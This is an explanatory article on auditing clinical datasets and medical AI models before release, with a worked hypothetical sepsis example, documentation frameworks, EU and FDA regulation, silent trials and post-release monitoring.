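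Choosing auditors with different skills causes the opposite error, an overestimate. If a radiologist and a statistician each find 10 problems and have only 1 in common, the formula gives a total of 100, but the overlap may be small because they were looking for different things. A mixed pair is still the better choice for the audit itself, because together they found 19 different problems.

Another way to estimate how many problems remain is to plant faults. Someone adds 20 known faults to a copy of the data, and an auditor who doesn't know what they are finds 15 of them, or 75%. If the auditor also finds 12 real problems, the estimated total of real problems is 12 ÷ 0.75, or 16, which again leaves 4 undiscovered. This works only if the planted faults are as hard to find as the real ones, and people can plant only the kinds of fault they already know about.

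## How to audit a clinical dataset before release

Auditors can't promise to find every problem, but they can work in a sensible order and decide in advance which results would stop the release. The cheap steps come first, so that a dataset with no traceable source fails the audit before anyone pays doctors to read charts.

### The order of work

| Step | Who does it and what they need | What stops the release |
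|---|---|---|
| 1. State the use | Clinicians who will act on the prediction; a written decision, patient group and moment of prediction | Nobody can name the decision that the prediction would change |
| 2. Trace the origin | Data manager; contact with whoever collected the records, and a list of past models and policies | Nobody can confirm where the records came from |
| 3. Check records and splits | Analyst; a code for each patient, and the time each value reached the record | Leakage that the analyst can't remove |
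| 4. Check labels | Two clinicians, and a third to settle disputes; full charts | More wrong labels than the limit set beforehand |
| 5. Rank shortcut risks | Analyst and someone who knows the wards' routines; recorded attributes | A strong shortcut that nobody can remove or justify |
| 6. Read an additive model | Analyst, doctors and nurses; a day together | A dangerous pattern that they can't edit, exclude or warn about |
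| 7. Search for weak subgroups | Analyst and clinicians; a trial model and enough cases | The model misses many more cases in a group that staff can't recognise |
| 8. Test at another site | A team there; its own records and labels | Performance below the limit set beforehand |
| 9. Run a silent trial | IT staff and clinicians; a live data feed | Live performance below the limit, or inputs that arrive too late |

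People who release only a dataset do the first seven steps, training trial models where a step needs one. Anyone who later builds a model from the dataset repeats steps 5 to 7 on that model and then does steps 8 and 9.

A dataset can fail some checks without being rejected. Anghel and colleagues propose four verdicts: not ready, exploratory only, ready with important limitations, and ready for model development. They based the scheme on the literature and their own experience and have not tested it, but the middle two verdicts are useful for a dataset that could support research but not patient care.

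### A sepsis dataset, step by step

Two hypothetical hospitals, A and B, want to release records of 60,000 adult admissions from 2019 to 2024, along with a model that predicts sepsis. Their first trial model has an AUC of 0.88 on held-out data.

**State the use.** Six hours after admission, the model will estimate each patient's risk of sepsis over the next 24 hours, and a nurse will examine the patients at highest risk. For 6,000 admissions, staff had already ordered antibiotics or a blood culture by the six-hour mark. The team removes these admissions from the dataset because staff would learn nothing new from an alert.

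**Trace the origin.** The team also removes about 3,500 admissions from a clinic that has closed, because nobody can explain how it recorded times. The data manager then learns that hospital B switched on an earlier sepsis alert in March 2022, which may have prevented sepsis in some patients after that date. The team doesn't know how many cases the alert prevented and can't undo its effect, so it adds a column that marks the period and discloses the problem.

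**Checking records and splits.** A database merger had duplicated 500 admissions, and removing the copies leaves 50,000 admissions. The original split had put some patients' admissions on both sides, and the laboratory had stamped each result with the time of the blood draw, not the time it reached the record. After the team splits by patient and uses the arrival times, the AUC is 0.84.

**Check labels.** The labels come from billing codes, which mark 2,000 admissions as sepsis. Two doctors read a blinded sample of 200 admissions with the code and 200 without it. Of those with the code, 140 had sepsis in the right period. Of those without it, four did. An error rate of 2% sounds small, but it applies to 48,000 admissions:

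0.70 × 2,000 = 1,400 cases found by the codes

0.02 × 48,000 = 960 cases missed

By this estimate, the codes miss about 41% of all cases. The estimate is based on only four errors, so the true number of missed cases could be from about 260 to 2,400. The hospitals had agreed to stop if more than 10% of the sepsis labels were wrong, and 30% are.

The team stops and rebuilds the label from test results and signs of organ damage. The new label marks 2,400 admissions. In a fresh sample, the doctors find that 92% of 200 new sepsis labels are right and that one case was missed among 400 other admissions. That passes, though the team can't rule out from this sample that the label still misses a fifth of cases. The team discloses this, and also that the label depends on someone having tested for infection, so cases that no one investigated stay unknown. The AUC is now 0.82.

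A model that receives only the list of tests ordered in the first six hours, without any results, has an AUC of 0.74. Much of the full model's accuracy may therefore come from a shortcut, which is to detect which patients doctors were already worried about. The team restricts its own model to vital signs and the blood tests that every patient gets on admission, and the AUC falls to 0.79. The team keeps the test orders in the released dataset, with a warning, because other researchers may have a legitimate use for them.

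The analyst reads an additive model and finds an odd dip in the temperature curve at exactly 37.0 °C. A nurse explains that software at hospital B enters 37.0 when someone skips the field. The analyst changes those entries to blanks where the software's log identifies them. The model also rates leukaemia patients as low risk, and the doctors explain that both hospitals give them preventive antibiotics. The team can't learn from these records what the patients' risk would be without the antibiotics, so it excludes them from the model's intended use and documents why.

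**Searching for weak subgroups.** The model finds 276 of the 460 sepsis cases in the test set (60%) at the chosen alert threshold. Many patients in one cluster of missed cases take beta-blockers, which slow the heart and so hide one of the signs of sepsis.

| Patients with sepsis | Cases | Found |
|---|---|---|
| Taking beta-blockers | 90 | 27 (30%) |
| Not taking them | 370 | 249 (67%) |

Adding the drug list as an input raises the first figure to 45 of 90 and the AUC to 0.80. The auditors have already studied these patients, so the gain needs to be confirmed on new patients. Only six of the 460 cases were under 25, which is too few to draw any conclusion about young adults.

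**Testing at another site.** At a third hospital the AUC is 0.74, above the agreed minimum of 0.70. But the model flags 29% of patients there, and the hospital's nurses can examine 25% at most. Raising the threshold solves this, but the model then finds 58% of cases instead of 62%. The hospitals now tell buyers to set the threshold locally.

**Run a silent trial.** In the first month, the model makes 30% of its predictions at hospital B without a blood count, because the laboratory sends results in batches. This breaks the rule about late inputs, so the team stops the trial, fixes the feed and starts again. Over the next six months, the model scores 0.77 on 4,000 admissions, 190 of them with sepsis. It finds 19 of 38 cases among patients on beta-blockers. This matches the earlier 50%, but the margin of error is 16 points either way.

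The hospitals release a model with a lower score than the one they started with, but they know much more about where it fails. They would still need a trial in which staff see the alerts to learn whether the nurses' visits prevent any deaths.

### Documents that record the audit

Outsiders would never learn most of what the two hospitals found if nobody wrote it down. *Datasheets for Datasets* (Gebru, Morgenstern and colleagues, 2018) proposes documenting datasets in the way that electronic components come with a sheet listing their operating limits. Whoever releases a dataset answers written questions about why they made it, what it contains, how they collected, cleaned and labelled it, which uses suit it, how they will distribute it and who will maintain it. The hospitals would record the old sepsis alert under collection and the exclusion of leukaemia patients under uses.

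The STANDING Together recommendations are specific to health data and focus on groups that a model might harm. Alderman, Palmer and colleagues (2025) published them in *Tackling algorithmic bias and promoting transparency in health datasets* after consulting more than 350 people in 58 countries. Of the 29 recommendations, 18 are for people who document datasets and cover matters such as which groups are missing or poorly represented and how staff recorded attributes like ethnicity. The other 11 are for people who use datasets, and include checking whether a dataset suits their purpose and comparing performance between groups.

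METRIC is closer to a list of things to measure. In *The METRIC-framework for assessing data quality for trustworthy AI in medicine*, Schwabe, Becker and colleagues (2024) reviewed the literature on data quality and arrived at 15 dimensions in five clusters: measurement process, timeliness, representativeness, informativeness and consistency. The temperatures of 37.0 would come under measurement process, and the six young adults under representativeness.

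For a model, the equivalent is a study report that follows TRIPOD+AI, the checklist that the two Kaggle tables failed on every provenance item.

Filling in these documents does not uncover faults in the data. If the nurse had not been in the room, the datasheet would have described the temperature column as complete.

### How far released datasets comply

Compliance is patchy, on limited evidence. In October 2026 the journal *Radiology: Artificial Intelligence* published TRAM-AI, a checklist of 14 items that 33 experts agreed on for judging whether a public imaging dataset is usable. Yesil (2026), in *New Checklist Finds Public Imaging Datasets Often Unusable*, reports what happened when its developers tried it on ten datasets:

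| Item | Datasets that met it |
|---|---|
| Trusted repository | 9 of 10 |
| Removal of patients' identities | 9 of 10 |
| Files matched to individual patients | 9 of 10 |
| Standard key for the training and test split | 3 of 10 |
| Automated check that the files are intact | 1 of 10 |

The missing split keys matter most, since teams that make their own splits can cause leakage. The high score for matching files to patients is reassuring, because users can at least split by patient. But ten datasets are too few to establish a rate for the thousands in circulation, and the checklist mainly covers whether developers can use the files, so a dataset could meet all 14 items and still have wrong labels.

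Public skin cancer image datasets rarely record patients' skin type or ethnicity. In *Characteristics of publicly available skin cancer image datasets*, Wen, Khan and colleagues (2022) examined 21 open collections with 106,950 images. About 2% of the images had a recorded skin type, and about 1% had a recorded ethnicity. The other 98% or so would need skin type labels before anyone could use them to test whether a model performs differently across skin types.

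### Mapping failures before they happen

The steps so far start from the data and ask what might be wrong. Liu, Glocker and colleagues (2022) work from the patient backwards in *The medical algorithmic audit*. Their procedure has these stages:

1. Define the scope: the model, its intended use and the harms that matter.
2. Map the clinical pathway and the parts of the system, and list how each part could fail, why, and what would happen to the patient.
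3. Collect the evidence, such as the datasheet, earlier test results and the model itself.
4. Test for the listed failures by studying the model's errors, comparing subgroups and deliberately giving it difficult or altered inputs.
5. Decide what to change, who will do it, and when to audit again.

The mapping stage borrows from failure modes and effects analysis, which engineers use on aircraft and medical equipment. In a common version, the team scores each failure from 1 to 5 for how severe it is, how likely it is and how hard it is to notice, then multiplies the scores. The sepsis team might get this:

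| Failure | Severity | Likelihood | Hard to notice | Product |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Beta-blockers hide sepsis | 5 | 3 | 4 | 60 |
| Staff use the model on leukaemia patients anyway | 5 | 2 | 4 | 40 |
| Blood counts arrive late | 3 | 4 | 2 | 24 |
| Too many alerts for the nurses | 2 | 4 | 1 | 8 |

The products of these scores are good enough for deciding what to test first, but they are less exact than they look because the scores are opinions. A rare failure that kills patients can rank below a common but minor one.

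Mapping also covers parts of the system that a dataset audit can't check. The mouth-screening application displayed the wrong names for its findings because of a fault between the model and the screen. A team that had listed every component would have had a reason to test that part of the system. But mapping still depends on somebody thinking of the failure. Liu and colleagues want hospitals and developers to share the work and report errors to each other, since ward staff see failures that developers never hear about.

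### What regulators require

In the European Union, Article 10 of the AI Act sets rules for the data used to develop high-risk AI systems. These systems include AI medical devices that need an outside assessment before sale, as most of those now available do. According to *Will the EU AI Act help to mitigate dataset bias* (Niemiec, Davis and Hauglid, 2026), training, validation and test data must be relevant, sufficiently representative, as free of errors as possible and complete for the intended purpose. Developers also have to consider the place and setting in which people will use the system.

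Several of the required practices correspond to steps in the audit. Developers must address the origin of the data, their assumptions about what the data measure, and biases that could harm patients, especially where a system's outputs influence its later inputs. The use of cost as a measure of illness is an example of such an assumption, and the old sepsis alert is an example of outputs influencing later inputs.

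These duties do not apply to medical devices yet. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) moved the date for devices to 2 August 2028, partly because the technical standards were late. Systems on the market by then are exempt unless their design changes significantly, although developers of systems for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030. The Commission has until August 2027 to specify where existing device law gives equal protection, and it can limit Article 10 in those cases.

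The law applies to developers of AI systems. A hospital that only publishes a dataset doesn't have to follow Article 10, but developers who use the dataset will need the information to comply.

The main US document on the subject is still a draft. The FDA's *Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Device Software Functions* (2025) recommends that manufacturers describe where their data came from, how they labelled it and how well it represents the intended patients. It includes an example of a model card, a short public summary of a model and its limits. The agency marks the draft as non-binding and not for implementation. *FDA to prioritize guidance on AI, surgical robots next year* (Taylor, 2026) reports that finalising the draft is among the agency's top priorities for the 2027 fiscal year.

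Two related FDA documents are final. *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2025) explains how a manufacturer can get planned updates to a model approved in advance. *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026) helps determine which software counts as a device.

Sepsis alerts are near that boundary. The CITI Program, which trains researchers, lists them among the time-critical alarms that the FDA still treats as devices. The National Law Review notes that the agency has removed most of the wording that automatically made time-critical software a device, but at least one such passage remains. The two invented hospitals would need legal advice before selling their model.

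### Will the rules reduce dataset bias?

Niemiec and colleagues expect Article 10 of the AI Act to help. Existing device law covers data quality only implicitly, through general requirements for safety and performance, while the AI Act explicitly requires developers to look for bias. Under the Act, notified bodies, the private organisations that assess devices, can also access the training and test data when they need it.

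Their doubts are about the details. The Act never defines bias, and it asks for "appropriate" measures without specifying any. Developers may use sensitive data such as ethnicity to look for bias only when other data won't work, and they must delete it once they have corrected the bias, so a later assessor may have nothing to check. The 2026 law moved this permission to a new article but kept the deletion rule and the ban on giving other parties access to data used under the permission. That ban could rule out an independent audit like the one that found the bias in the cost algorithm.

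In *EU’s AI Act Delays Let High-Risk Systems Dodge Oversight* (Soares, 2026), a former negotiator of the Act warns that systems sold before the deadline may stay outside the Act indefinitely. Sergey Lagodinsky, a member of the European Parliament, thinks delaying the deadline encourages companies to sell their riskiest systems early. This incentive may be weaker for clinical models, because developers who frequently retrain a model will eventually make a significant change, which would bring it under the Act.

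Manufacturers accept the aim of the AI requirements but object to how they are imposed. Their trade association, MedTech Europe (2026), wanted them built into device law rather than added as a second set of obligations alongside it. *A Single Regulatory Framework for AI‑Enabled Medical Devices* (St John Lynch, Loughran and colleagues, 2026) describes a similar proposal that the Commission made in December 2025. Team-NB, the notified bodies' association, holds that developers would face the same requirements either way. But Stephen Gilbert, a specialist in device regulation, told Medical Device Network that it was uncertain how, when or even whether all the requirements would be added to device law, though his main concern was human oversight and transparency, not data.

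The question is open again. On 3 December 2026 the European Parliament's health committee backed removing AI requirements that appear in both laws, according to Calea Europeană's *PE sprijină stimularea inovării și dezvoltarea de noi dispozitive medicale*.

No medical device has yet had to comply with Article 10, so any claim about its effects is a prediction. The rules will probably help most with faults that developers could find with ordinary effort but currently don't have to look for, such as untraceable records. They can do less about a group like the patients on beta-blockers, because a developer could meet every requirement in good faith and never think of them.

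### Silent trials

The best remaining protection against problems an audit misses is to test the model in a silent trial before anyone relies on it. The model runs on live patients' data, but the staff treating those patients don't see its output, so its mistakes can't affect anyone's care.

*The silent trial* (Kwong, Erdman and colleagues, 2022) describes a silent trial of a model trained to recognise, from ultrasound images, which infants with a swollen kidney had a blockage. The model's AUC was 0.90 in development but 0.50 in the silent trial, no better than guessing. The team found that the new infants differed in age and in which kidney was blocked, and that the image format had changed. After they corrected for these differences, the AUC was between 0.85 and 0.91 on two further groups of silent-trial patients.

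An audit of the original dataset might have exposed the narrow age range or an imbalance between left and right, but it could not have revealed an image format that came later. The trial exposed both kinds of problem without anyone having to name them in advance, which no check on the data alone can do.

A silent trial can also miss problems, because it covers one place and a few months and includes few patients from rare groups. It doesn't show how staff will respond to the alerts. The result also depends on the scoring method, as it did in the silent run of the second Epic Sepsis Model, so a team has to choose a method beforehand that matches the decision staff will make.

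### Monitoring after release

Patients and hospitals keep changing, so the checks have to continue. *Clinical Trial Design and Regulatory Requirements for Artificial Intelligence* (Shanmugam, Rajendran and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 56 papers and official documents and found that requirements differ widely between countries. It calls for oversight throughout a device's life instead of a single validation. The AI Act will require developers to monitor high-risk systems after sale, and the FDA (2026) has asked for comments on how to monitor devices that use generative AI.

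Monitoring becomes harder once staff act on a model's output. Suppose the sepsis model correctly flags 100 patients who are about to develop sepsis, and early treatment prevents it in 30 of them. Those 30 correct alerts will look like false alarms in the records. If the developers retrain on those records, the new model will learn that such patients are at low risk of sepsis, which repeats the asthma mistake.

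The hospitals can track signs that don't have this weakness, such as how many inputs are missing, how many alerts go out each day and whether the patients' ages and test results have shifted. They can also record every alert and what the nurse did about it. To learn whether the alerts help, they could introduce them ward by ward in random order and compare wards that have them with wards still waiting.

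Rare groups remain a problem. At the rate in the test set, the two hospitals will see about five sepsis cases a year in patients under 25, so they would need about twenty years to collect a hundred. Only pooling results with other hospitals would shorten the wait.

### Costs and paperwork

In the invented example, the two rounds of label checks covered 1,000 charts. At 15 minutes a chart, two readers need a total of 500 hours, or about three months of full-time work for one doctor, before the third reader settles any disputes. The silent trial delayed the release by seven months. A large company can handle the work and the delay, but a university group with a small grant may not be able to, and strict rules could leave the field to companies that publish less about their data.

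A small team can still write down the intended use, ask where the records came from and split the data by patient. These steps take only days, and in the example they removed 10,000 unsuitable admissions. If the team doesn't have the resources to check the labels, it can release the data for research only and state that nobody has checked them.

A more serious objection is that audits turn into paperwork. Once a journal or regulator requires a form, people learn to fill it in, and readers can't tell a thorough search from a hasty one. The TRAM-AI pilot is at least consistent with this worry. Nine in ten datasets had a trusted repository, but one in ten had an automated check that its files were intact. Niemiec and colleagues expect that developers could find it daunting to document every aspect of a system's setting, and when a form is daunting, developers tend to give stock answers. Gebru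 and colleagues anticipated some of this and advised against automating datasheets, because much of their benefit comes from making people think about the questions.

An audit form is harder to fake when it requires results that somebody can check, such as "Two doctors read 400 charts and found 64 errors," rather than a statement like "We checked the labels." Stopping rules help for the same reason, provided the team writes them down before it sees any results and gives the power to stop the release to someone whose job doesn't depend on the release. The team can also test the audit by planting faults in the dataset. If the auditors find none of them, their signed checklist is little evidence that the dataset is sound.
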